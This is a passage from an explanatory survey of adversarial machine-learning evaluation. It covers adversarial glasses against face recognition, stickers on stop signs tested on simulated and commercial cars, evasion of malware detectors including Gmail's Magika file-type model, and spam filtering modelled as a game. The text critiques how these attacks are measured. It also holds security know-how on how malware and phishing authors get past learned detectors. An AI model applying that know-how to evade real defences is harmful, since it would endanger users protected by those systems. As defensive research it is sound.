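Changing the network can matter even more. According to the slides, Mahmood Sharif, the first wearer, passed for the television presenter Carson Daly with 100% success in the 2016 trials. The later paper reused the 2016 method with the same wearer and target but the larger OpenFace network, and the attack worked in 0% of frames. OpenFace had been trained on images that included glasses, and Sharif also moved his head more, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

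Sharif and colleagues tested an attacker who doesn't know the network's parameters by running the frames that had dodged one network through a network with the other architecture. The last column shows the result after subtracting the rate for harmless frames.

| Designed against → tested on | Still dodged | Harmless frames (digital) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small VGG → small OpenFace | 44% | 14% | 30 points |
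| Large VGG → large OpenFace | 52% | 22% | 30 points |
| Small OpenFace → small VGG | 28% | 3% | 25 points |
| Large OpenFace → large VGG | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

The glasses sometimes fool an unfamiliar network, but much less often than the 97% average. The attacker at the checkpoint would need to impersonate someone, and the paper doesn't report the same test for impersonation.

### Testing on very few people

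*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers on hats, clothes and glasses meant to defeat cameras. Six of the papers reported tests on one to ten people each, and the seventh didn't give a number. Only one, an eyewear study with three wearers, reported age, gender and race. Many of the participants were the researchers or their friends and colleagues, so nobody could tell whether skin colour, height or the way people wore the clothes affected the results.

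The number of wearers a trial needs depends on the claim. One wearer is enough to show that a system can be fooled, but estimating the share of people for whom an attack works takes more. If it works for all three people tested, the one-sided 95% lower limit on that share is only 37%, even if the three were a random sample. The first wearer's results with the 2016 glasses show how much people can differ.

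Advocates have asked several members of the review team about using such attacks in high-risk settings. Someone who relies on glasses to hide from a hostile government could be harmed if the test group was too small. Albert and colleagues therefore want tests to include people who are disproportionately surveilled, and papers to describe participants and methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They also found that none of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval.

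### The targets that did not work

When an impersonation failed, the team tried another random target. The table in the paper lists the number of targets for each of the 12 reported impersonations:

1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 22.

The 68% average covers only the 12 successful impersonations and leaves out ten failed targets. An attack that worked in 3% of frames was counted as a success elsewhere, so it seems roughly right to assume that the failed targets had no successful frames. On that assumption, the average over all 22 targets is 37%. Only four of the 12 impersonations worked with the first target tried.

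An attacker who needs to pass for any one of several hundred employees, no matter which, can try targets on a computer and discard the bad ones, although colours that print badly show up only on paper. At the staffed checkpoint, the wearer must pass for one chosen employee, so the result for the first target is a better guide to whether the attack would work there. Choosing the best of 48 patterns is less of a problem, because the team did this on the computer before filming, and a white-box attacker could do the same.

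Discarding targets also affects the comparison between methods. The table gives the 2016 method's result on the final targets, on which the generator had already succeeded. If the targets had been chosen for the older method instead, its 31% might have been higher.

### From frames to a login or a protest

Bauer describes glasses that make a network misclassify 90% of video frames. Bauer estimates that they would defeat a laptop's face login 100% of the time but would have no chance of keeping the wearer unrecognised at a political protest. Bauer calls the claim about the protest "unhappy speculation", but simple arithmetic supports it.

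The login may need only one good frame. If each frame independently shows the laptop's owner 90% of the time, the chance of at least one success in two frames is 1 − 0.1², or 99%. The protester needs every frame to work. Over 100 independent frames, the chance is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027, or about one in 38,000.

Neighbouring video frames aren't independent, though. They show almost the same pose in the same light, so an attack tends to succeed or fail on all of them together. If 100 frames consist of ten poses with ten nearly identical frames each, the protester's chance is closer to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Correlation lowers the chance of success for the person at the laptop, because if the light is wrong for the first frame, it is probably wrong for the next one too.

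The eyeglass trials show this clustering. If the wearer had dodged recognition in each frame with an independent probability of 97%, only about 10% of 75-frame videos would have contained no correct identification, but seven of the 12 dodging videos contained none. A surveillance system that raised an alarm at the first correct match would have caught the wearer in the other five, so the success rate per video is 58%.

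Each video also covered only seven or eight seconds, if the camera recorded 30 frames a second. A protest lasts for hours and has cameras at many angles, so the glasses have many more separate chances to fail. Bauer suggests that people under surveillance might instead want to "appear" in many places at once to exhaust their pursuers. A few false sightings could be enough for that.

### Stickers on stop signs

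Knocking over a stop sign is easier than computing stickers for it, but trials with signs are the best evidence of whether a model's errors affect a whole system. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues reported stickers that made a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and others that hid the sign from an object detector. The hiding stickers worked about 63.5% of the time from up to 30 feet away. These results came from vision models tested on their own, not as part of a self-driving car, although newspapers reported that stickers could confuse self-driving cars.

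Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether five such attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs and filmed them from a driving lane at distances of 4 to 45 metres. From the videos they calculated how often a detector missed the sign in each stretch of road. A simulator then dropped detections at random at the same rates, while driving software tracked objects, planned a route and controlled the brakes. In ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour, the simulated car never ran the sign, even though one attack had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector.

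Whether an attack works depends partly on when the detector misses the sign. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake. One attack hid the sign well at greater distances, but the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracking software registered the sign in time and later misses made no difference.

The 71.2% figure for the 2018 stickers also lacks a control. It was measured on YOLO v2, an older detector that had trouble detecting distant signs of any kind, so it may have missed some of the signs even without the stickers.

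| Distance | Detector finds the plain sign | Detector finds the sign with stickers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

On average across the study's nine stretches of road, the detector missed the plain sign 66.4% of the time. The stickers added less than five percentage points to that rate, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

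Despite its perfect record, the simulated car may still be vulnerable to stickers. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70% (presumably percentage points, since it started at zero). The simulator also dropped each detection independently, whereas real stickers might hide a sign for many frames in a row, which would give the tracker fewer chances to register it.

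### Trials with commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a car's perception system in real driving conditions. Success against one system can't show how common the weakness is.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 on the empty roof of a parking structure. They used three published hiding attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed each attack against two publicly available detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

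In all three control runs, every car displayed every unaltered sign it supported. Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, two succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to unfamiliar models.

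Those earlier rates did not predict which attacks worked. The 2018 stickers produced one of the two successes, though their reported transfer rate was only 18.9%. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, by the usual one-sided 95% limit. Wang and colleagues think a few more runs would change little, because the car gets many chances to detect the sign on each approach, and they note that earlier tests on commercial cars used one run each. But they drove at 5 miles per hour for safety. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at that speed, and less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour, so the attacks had to hide the sign for much longer than they would on a road.

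They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands. The trial measured only what the display showed, so it doesn't establish whether any car would have failed to stop.

The cars' memory probably explains many of the failures. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models still remembered it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could register it, while a fake sign has to work only once. With m independent moments and a success rate of p at each, the chances are

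hiding: pᵐ, and making a sign appear: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If p is 0.5 and m is 5, hiding works 3% of the time and a fake sign works 97% of the time. The same difference applies to the protester and the person at the laptop.

The team used these formulas to re-examine the three hiding attacks, this time with signs up to 30 metres away and full knowledge of the detector.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Success in the worst stretch | Estimated success against a car with memory |
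| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 (the 2018 stickers) | 56.8% | 10.0%, at 5–10 m | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6%, at 5–10 m | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1%, at 15–20 m | 5.2% |

The percentages in the last column are uncertain, and the ranking of the attacks is more reliable. The calculation treats success at one moment as independent of success at the next, and averages over guesses about how quickly a car memorises a sign, from 0.05 seconds to one second. At 25 miles per hour, the formula gives the 2018 stickers roughly a 10% chance if the car needs one second, and practically none if it needs a tenth of a second.

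### The same patch from many positions

An average over many camera positions can also hide which positions the attack works from. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 pictures of each. The patches produced the chosen wrong label in 45.3% of all the pictures.

| Distance | Less than 15° from head-on | 15° to 45° | 45° or more |
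| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| 3 m or more | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

The 66.9% in the middle row is odd, since a patch should be harder to read from the side. The cells may reflect different objects. Even so, a single number would be a poor guide for deciding where to put a camera.

Photographing every patch from every position takes too long, so Yuan and Zhang build a three-dimensional model of a real scene from photographs, attach the patch to an object in it, and render the scene from new positions. A common shortcut is to warp a flat picture of the patch and paste it onto a photograph. For the close, steep views in which the real patch worked 0.2% of the time, the shortcut predicted a success rate of 59.9% and the three-dimensional model predicted 0%.

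Overall, the model predicted a success rate of 46.0%, and the real rate was 45.3%. Yuan and Zhang report this as 99.3% consistency, but the two rates are this close partly because the model's overestimates at some positions offset its underestimates at others. For nearly head-on views from 3 metres or more, it predicted 42.2% when the real rate was 24.7%, while at some closer positions its predictions were too low. Drivers need to see road signs from much farther than 3 metres, so the method is least reliable at the distances that matter most for cars. Yuan and Zhang therefore base their main conclusions on near and medium distances.

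They then compared ways of designing patches. Without Expectation Over Transformation, a patch almost never worked away from the position it was designed for. Including changes of angle, size and perspective in the search helped most. The penalty for unprintable colours made little difference, but these patches were rendered and never printed, so the result doesn't conflict with the eyeglass trials, in which frames with unprintable colours failed more often.

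### When a stronger attacker does worse

Trials of a defence also need a check for hardness inversion, which is Gilmer and colleagues' term for a defence appearing stronger against a stronger attacker. Suppose a team tests a defended face-recognition camera. Glasses designed against a substitute network fool it 60% of the time, but glasses designed with full knowledge of the camera's own network fool it only 20% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge could also use the first pair of glasses, so that attacker's true success rate is at least 60%. The team measured 20% because its search for a pattern was weak.

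The same reasoning applies to digital and physical attacks. Someone who can edit the image file can always submit a photograph of the printed glasses, so a digital attack should succeed at least as often as a physical one under the same rules. The results for the generator's glasses fit this, with impersonation rates of 88% to 100% digitally and 68% on camera.

The estimates for cars with memory look suspicious by this standard. The 2018 stickers have an estimated success rate of 6.6% when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, but 14.5% when they are transferred to unfamiliar detectors. For FTE, the two figures are 5.2% and 11.0%. The first figure in each pair comes from one detector and the second is an average over six others, some of which may be easy to fool or may often miss plain signs, so this isn't a strict inversion. Wang and colleagues could check whether differences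 between the detectors explain the gap by testing both sets of stickers on the same detector, with a plain sign as the control.

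## Applying the same questions to malware detection

A malware author edits the file that the detector reads, so they don't have to worry about light, head movement or a guard, as someone wearing printed glasses does. But the edited file must still work as a program.

A learned malware detector is a model that labels files malicious or harmless. Most of the detectors below use static features, which are properties that software can compute without running the file, such as its size or the system functions it uses. The form from the checkpoint example looks like this for a typical malware author:

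| Entry | A malware author facing a learned detector |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Run a harmful program on someone's computer, for example to steal passwords, by having the detector label it harmless |
| Knowledge | Anything from a few verdicts to the full model, if its owner has published it |
| Starting point | Often a program the author has already written, but they can also write another |
| Possible actions | Any change to the file |
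| Limits | The program must run and do its work |
| Observer | Usually nobody reads the bytes beforehand; analysts and monitoring software may catch the program later |
| Order of play | The defender trains a model, the author adapts, and the defender updates the model |
| Cost | Skill, time for testing, and the loss of the program once defenders recognise it |

The action space is content-constrained, so the new file doesn't have to resemble the old one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why it can make sense to count changes to a picture or a sentence: people decide its correct label, and they often see the same input as the model. Neither reason applies to malware, because a file is malicious if it does harm when it runs, and changing 100 bytes is no more obvious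 than changing ten.

### From features back to programs

The attacker works in the problem space, which contains the real objects they can make, here programs. The detector works in the feature space, which contains the numbers it computes from those objects. There is no general way to turn a list of malware features back into a program. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and hardening malware detectors, calls this the inverse mapping problem. The distinction between the two spaces hardly matters for digital images, because anyone can save a list of pixel values as a picture. Computing malware features is also not differentiable, so an attacker can't follow a gradient from the model's output back to the code.

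Some lists of features match no program. For example, many detectors record what share of a file's bytes has each of the 256 possible values. These shares must add up to 100%, so a search in the feature space that raises one share without changing the others produces a list that no file can have.

Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues set out what a real attack has to satisfy in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), which they presented at a security conference in 2020. Their framework has four constraints:

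- Available transformations: the attacker can use only changes that they know how to make to a real program.
- Preserved semantics: the changed program must still do what the original did.
- Plausibility: the program must look realistic to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive any cleaning that the defender does before running the model, such as removing code that never runs.

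Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace the last constraint with "absent artifacts" in the extended version. The attack should leave no traces that give it away.

A real change to a program usually also alters features that the attacker did not mean to alter. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If φ(P) is the list of features of a program P, and P′ is the changed program, then

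φ(P′) = φ(P) + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effect. An attack works only if the detector errs on the whole sum. Pierazzi and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient conditions for such attacks to exist, and they distinguish two ways to search for them. A gradient-driven search begins with the features that matter most to the model and looks for real changes that affect them. A problem-driven search makes real changes and keeps those that help.

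### A detector with three features

A toy detector shows how far the feasible programs can be from the inputs that a norm limit allows. It computes three yes-or-no features, with 1 for yes:

- A: the program loads the printing library.
- B: the program encrypts files with an older system function.
- C: the program encrypts files with a newer function that does the same job.

The attacker's program has the features 0, 1, 0. It needs to encrypt files, and the attacker can make only two changes: load the printing library, and replace the older function with the newer one, which turns B off and C on together. The detector lets a program through only if its features are 1, 0, 1, because most harmless programs in its training data had those features.

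| A, B, C | Features changed (L0) | Can the attacker make it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes, it is the original |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | Yes, by loading the library |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | No, the program could no longer encrypt files |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | No, the attacker can only replace the function |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | Yes, by replacing the function |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | No, the program could no longer encrypt files |
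| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | No, the attacker can only replace the function |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3 | Yes, by making both changes |

An L0 limit of 2 allows seven inputs. Four of them match no program the attacker can make, and the limit excludes the one working program that evades the detector. A researcher who tested this detector with that limit would report an attack success rate of zero. Raising the limit to 3 adds the missing program but still allows the four impossible inputs, so no L0 limit allows exactly the inputs the attacker can produce.

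In this example, the attacker wants to turn B off, so δ = (0, −1, 0). Replacing the function also turns C on, which is a side effect, so η = (0, 0, 1). The attack fails if the defender's preprocessing ignores libraries that a program loads but never uses, because A then goes back to 0 and the detector flags the program.

The attacker can change some features in only one direction. For example, a program that already needs the printing library can't drop it. If the attacker's program had started with A at 1, only two of the eight inputs would have been feasible.

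### The objection to small-norm defences

Gilmer and colleagues found at least two papers that defended malware detectors against attackers who could change only a limited number of a program's features (an L0 limit). They find it implausible that malware authors would start from a random malicious file in the training data or limit how many features they change. Malware authors care about the defender's features only when that helps them. They can rewrite a program in a vast number of ways without losing its essential function, and sophisticated ones already produce viruses that take a new form with each copy. In *Phantomware*, a paper on training detectors with very little data, Rullo (2026) adds that a malware family may change how it does harm, so even the assumption that attackers preserve every function is a simplification.

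A norm-bounded test in the feature space can be too harsh as well as too lenient. Failing it matters only if the attacker can make the changes it allows, and malware authors often can't. Suppose another toy detector made only one mistake, on the input 0, 0, 0. It would fail a test with an L0 limit of 1, even though the attacker could not make any program that gets past it.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a malware detector can be useful without resisting every attack if its features are hard for attackers to change. Operators often assume that a motivated attacker could fool the detector, and use it where few attackers have a reason to try. For example, it might look for known malware that unsophisticated attackers reuse, or sort malicious files so that the right expert sees each one.

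*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) uses the kind of limit that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. Its attacker knows the whole model and can change a program's features by at most ε under an Lp norm, where ε "is chosen to preserve malware functionality". The defence spends more computation on files that the model classifies with low confidence, and rounds their features more coarsely. It reduced the average attack success rate from 72.3% to 34.4%, while accuracy on unaltered files fell only from 91.4% to 91.0%. It needed 1.76 times as much computation as the undefended model. Adversarial training reduced the attack success rate to 28.6%, but needed ten times as much.

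No value of ε can separate working programs from broken ones, as the threat model requires. In the toy example, one change of size 1 gives a working program and another gives a broken one. The experiments used 800,000 samples from EMBER, which describes each file with 2,381 features. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that EMBER contains only these features and not the programs themselves. This makes it hard to check whether a change breaks a program, because there is no program to run.

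Chaudhary and Doppalpudi did test attacks that were supposed to keep the programs working, and reported an overall success rate of 24.9%. They checked four properties, such as whether the file's structure and its table of imported functions were valid. A file can pass all four checks and still do nothing, because none of them runs it. The paper also gives a combined pass rate of 92.4%, which appears to be the average of the four rates. At most 87.3% of the files can have passed all four checks, because only 87.3% passed the hardest one.

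There is also a sign of hardness inversion, because an attack that took the defence into account succeeded less often (31.5%) than a standard attack that ignored it (37.2%). Unless the two attacks had different limits, the search in the adaptive attack was too weak. The 34.4% figure is best read as a comparison between defences on lists of numbers, not as an estimate of how often real malware would get through.

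### Training on features or on whole programs

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests both kinds of attack on the same detector. The detector turns each Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. Its operator updates it every month because an old model gets worse as malware changes. The data covered malware from March to December 2024, with five monthly updates.

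The first attack, PGD, relied on full knowledge of the model and could change every pixel of the image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The new image did not have to match a working program. The second attack, MalGuise, changed the program itself in ways that preserve its function, and used only the detector's score. Li and colleagues then trained defended versions of the detector on examples from one attack or the other. The table shows four of the nine detectors, with results averaged over the five months and three false-alarm rates between 0.5% and 2%.

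| Examples used in training | PGD succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attacks | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Images changed by PGD | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Recent programs changed by MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Recent and older programs changed by MalGuise | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training against PGD made a large difference against PGD but little or none against MalGuise. The drop from 12.9% to 10.2% is small compared with the month-to-month standard deviation of about seven to nine points. Of the six detectors trained against PGD, four did slightly worse against MalGuise than the undefended detector. Training on altered programs did not help against PGD either, but this matters less because an attacker would still have to find a program that matches each image PGD produces.

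This supports the objection that resistance to small changes in features is weak evidence of resistance to real programs, though only for one detector. The low success rates for MalGuise also need some care. Li and colleagues counted only malware that all nine detectors recognised before the attack, which left the 54 to 541 programs a month that were easiest for the defender. The attack could enlarge a file by at most 5% and had a fixed number of attempts. When Li and colleagues ran it on another published detector, it succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the 12.9% reflects this detector's design more than any general weakness of the attack.

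Altering whole programs takes a defender a lot of time. The last detector in the table took 18.4 hours to train each month, almost all of it spent attacking the older programs, while the undefended one took about a quarter of an hour. Checking that each altered program still works takes extra time, since someone has to run it in an isolated environment. The defended detector also missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware.

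Rullo avoids this work by training detectors on artificial feature lists that match no existing program, and reports better detection of new variants. This is reasonable for training, because a model can learn from examples that nobody could build. But resisting such examples in a test is not evidence that a detector would resist an attacker, who needs programs that can be built.

### A production email system

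Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied the system that checks attachments in Gmail. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow, so the system works in stages. A fast check first looks for known malware. Other software, including a neural network called Magika, then identifies the file's type, and the system sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find malicious PDFs.

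Unlike putting stickers on stop signs, this attack is easier than the alternative, because fooling the file-type model is easier than fooling a specialised scanner. A white-box attack was also realistic, because Google had published Magika and the copy in Gmail had the same parameters. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker first writes the malware and then alters it to get past the system, because the two jobs take different skills. The attacker therefore starts with a particular malware file, but the altered file need not resemble it.

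They first ignored whether the altered files would still work. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes fooled the model 90% of the time. They then tested seven common types, allowing only changes that kept the file valid and preserved its function. The attack needed 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with no limit on the number of bytes it always succeeded. The two tests used different mixtures of files, but they suggest that the constraints of the problem space made this attack only slightly harder. One reason is that Magika reads just 1,536 bytes of each file, however long the file is.

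Nasr and colleagues tested the whole system in only one demonstration. With Gmail's permission, they sent an altered malicious PDF to another account of their own, and it arrived. The file also had to get past other checks, and the changes this required could stop it from opening normally on some computers. They confirmed that the malware still worked for the files in the demonstration, but did not confirm this for every file type.

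The researchers then looked for a defence that Google could use while leaving the original model public. The simplest was to train a private copy with different random choices. Attacks designed on the public model succeeded against this copy 35% of the time when they changed ten bytes. But attackers could recover much of the lost success by training several substitute models and designing changes that fooled all of them. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15.

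The defence Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more. More rounds would hide the patterns the model needs to recognise file types. The attacker can still train substitute models, but has to guess the key. In the test, an attacker with 512 substitutes, each with a different key, changed 50 bytes and succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

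These byte counts measure how difficult an attack is and allow comparisons between defences, but they do not limit what an attacker can do. Most common file types have room for more than 1,000 changed bytes, and Nasr and colleagues found that even random changes can fool the defended model if there are enough of them. An attacker who obtained the key, or who could send the live system a very large number of test files, might also succeed. Nasr and colleagues accept this because they aimed to stop the file-type model being the weakest part of the system.

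### Detectors that are robust by design

Gimenez and colleagues replace the norm limit with a stated set M of transformations, such as adding a section to a file. A detector is robust for M if no sequence of these transformations, however long, can change its verdict on a program from malicious to harmless.

One way to achieve this is to use only features that the transformations can't lower, together with a monotonic model, whose suspicion score never falls when a feature rises. The proof is short. If transformations in M turn program P into P′, then no feature of P′ is lower than the same feature of P. The model f is monotonic, so

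f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)).

If P scores above the malware threshold, so does P′. Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one that works on suitably processed features.

The toy detector needs such processing, because replacing the encryption function lowers B by 1. The replacement also raises C by 1, so the defender can use the sum S = B + C instead, which stays the same. A detector that flags every program with S of at least 1 catches all four programs that the attacker can make, but it also flags harmless programs that encrypt files, such as backup tools.

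The experiments show the same drawback on real programs. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand that are difficult to lower, and compared them with EMBER's much larger set. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detector had recognised, and counted the programs it still detected after every attack. The table shows the results for gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen malicious program a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

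| Features | Model | AUC | Programs that no attack got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic | 76.2% | 100% |

The proof requires both a monotonic model and features that attackers cannot lower. A monotonic model did not help with the EMBER features, because attackers can lower many of them. With the 40 features, the guarantee lowered AUC by 16 points and raised robustness only from 99% to 100%. Gimenez and colleagues prefer a model without the guarantee, a random forest with an AUC of 94.6% and a robustness of 98.5%. However, the 99% was measured against only eight attacks, each limited to one minute, whereas the guarantee covers every sequence of transformations in M.

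They also tried to learn M from 1,033 examples of attacks. A random forest using only the EMBER features that never decreased in those examples had an AUC of 95.2%, and none of the test attacks succeeded against it. This result is better than the one with the 40 features, but it has no proof. The examples and the tests seem to use the same attack software, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle a transformation missing from the examples.

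The proof also holds only for the listed transformations. Gimenez and colleagues chose features meant to be hard to change for an attacker without the source code, such as a customer who rents malware. The author in the form above has the source code and could remove or rewrite parts that the customer can't, so the guarantee doesn't cover the author. Still, an operator can see from M which attackers the guarantee covers, but can't tell from a value of ε which programs it includes.

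### Time until detection

For the printed glasses, the main observer stands at the entrance during the attack. For malware, the person who opens an attachment sees at most the document on the screen, which changes to hidden parts of the file don't affect. The important observers mostly come later. Monitoring software may detect what the program does when it runs, and an analyst may examine a suspicious copy. Defenders can then add a signature, a pattern that identifies the program, and block further copies on every computer that receives the update.

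Plausibility, in the sense used by Pierazzi and colleagues, therefore matters when an analyst looks at the program, which may be days after the detector has let it through. The useful measure of an attack's stealth is the time until someone detects it and acts. If defenders have a 5% chance each day of recognising a program, it lasts 20 days on average and has a 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% chance of lasting more than 30.

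This can reverse a ranking based on success rates. Suppose one program gets past the detector on 90% of the computers it reaches, but behaves so conspicuously that defenders block it everywhere after one day. Another gets past on only 50% of computers but lasts for 20 days. On average, the first gives the attacker 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 days of use per computer reached, and the second gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 days.

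Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, Li and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues, and Gimenez and colleagues all report success against a detector at a single moment. To estimate time until detection, a researcher would have to run the altered programs in an isolated network with monitoring software and analysts, and record when each is recognised. The result would depend on how many computers the program reaches, since every additional copy gives defenders another chance to find it.

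## Applying the same questions to spam and phishing detection

Spam and phishing messages, unlike malicious programs, which can work without anyone reading them, depend on a person who reads them and then does something, such as buying a product or typing in a password. The recipient is therefore both the attacker's target and an observer who can stop the attack.

A spammer advertises to a very large number of people and needs only a few to respond. A phisher poses as a bank or another organisation the recipient trusts, often to collect a password through a fake login page. The entries below are illustrative.

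| Entry | Spammer | Phisher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Get an advertisement past the filter and sell something to a few readers | Get a message and a fake page past the detectors and have the recipient type in a password |
| Knowledge | Can open an account with the mail provider and see which test messages arrive | The same, and can check whether browsers block the page |
| Starting point | Usually none | The real organisation's page, which the phisher copies |
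| Possible actions | Any wording, pictures, links and sender's name | The same, and any change to the fake page |
| Limits and observer | The recipient must understand the offer | The recipient must believe that the message and page are real |
| Order of play | Both sides adapt, over and over | The same, but a phisher may attack a given person only once |
| Cost | Almost nothing per message; lost sales if the message is hard to read | Building the page, and replacing it when a blocklist includes it |

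A spammer can tolerate an odd-looking message. Suppose a clearly written advertisement gets past the filter 1% of the time, and one in 10,000 people who receive it buys something. A million copies then bring in one sale. If a garbled version gets past the filter half the time but puts off half the buyers, a million copies bring in 25 sales.

A phisher has less freedom, because a page that looks wrong may lose the recipient's trust. The page must carry a payload (the login form) and also be a non-suspicious input. Some detectors make this harder by analysing the same features that the recipient sees. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a security company's detector that compares each page with the real pages of well-known brands. It blocks pages that it classifies with high confidence as imitations, lets through pages that look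 unlike every brand, since they may belong to unfamiliar businesses, and sends doubtful pages to a human analyst. The phisher therefore needs a page that resembles the brand to the recipient but not to the detector.

### Paying for each change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a sender and a filter. Each change to a message carries a penalty for the sender, who gains something if the filter lets the message through. The filter is penalized for its mistakes. It is a naive Bayes classifier, which in effect scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in wanted mail, and adds up the scores.

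Suppose a filter blocks any message with a total score of 4 or more. An advertisement contains "free" (2 points), "pills" (3) and "offer" (1), so it scores 6 and the filter blocks it. Delivery is worth 10 to the sender. The sender can make three changes, each at most once, and each has a cost that represents sales lost because the new text is less clear or less attractive.

| Change | Score falls by | Cost to the sender |
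| --- | --- | --- |
| Misspell "pills" | 3 | 4 |
| Write "no charge" instead of "free" | 2 | 2 |
| Add a word from ordinary mail, such as "meeting" | 1 | 1.5 |

The score has to fall by at least 3. Misspelling "pills" would be enough, but the other two changes together would also be enough and would subtract less from the sender's gain, only 3.5. The sender makes those two and gains 6.5. If delivery were worth only 3, the sender would give up.

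The filter can also calculate this. Suppose its training mail contains 60 wanted messages and 10 spam messages that look like the altered advertisement. An ordinary filter gives such a message a 10 / 70 ≈ 14% chance of being spam. But if another 150 spam messages have the original wording, and their senders will all make the easiest change, the filter should count 160 spam messages and 60 wanted ones, which raises the chance of spam to 160 / 220, or about 73%.

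Blocking all 220 of these messages stops 160 spam messages and loses 60 wanted ones, which is worthwhile only if losing a wanted message is less than about 2.7 times as bad as receiving a spam message. If it is ten times as bad, the filter should let all 220 through, and the sender's trick works even though the filter's owner understands it.

Dalvi and colleagues solve one round of this game. They find the sender's best response to an ordinary filter and then the filter's best response to that sender. A sender who learns about the new filter can respond again.

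This model gives a good reason to limit the number of words a sender changes. If each change costs c and delivery is worth V, a profit-seeking sender changes fewer than V / c words, which is at most four when V = 10 and c = 2. This L0 limit comes from the sender's budget and doesn't require the new message to resemble the old one. Gilmer and colleagues, who reject L0 limits for malware, exempt the 2004 paper from their criticism because it gives a realistic justification for the limit.

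This justification depends on c, though, and c can change. In 2004, a sender who replaced many words either spent time rewriting the message or made it harder to read. A language model can rewrite an advertisement fluently for very little money. If each version sells as well as the original, c is close to zero and V / c barely limits how many words the sender can change. The sender still has to mention the product and tell the reader how to buy it, so a content constraint would describe this sender better than a count of changed words.

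### Finding a cheap message that passes

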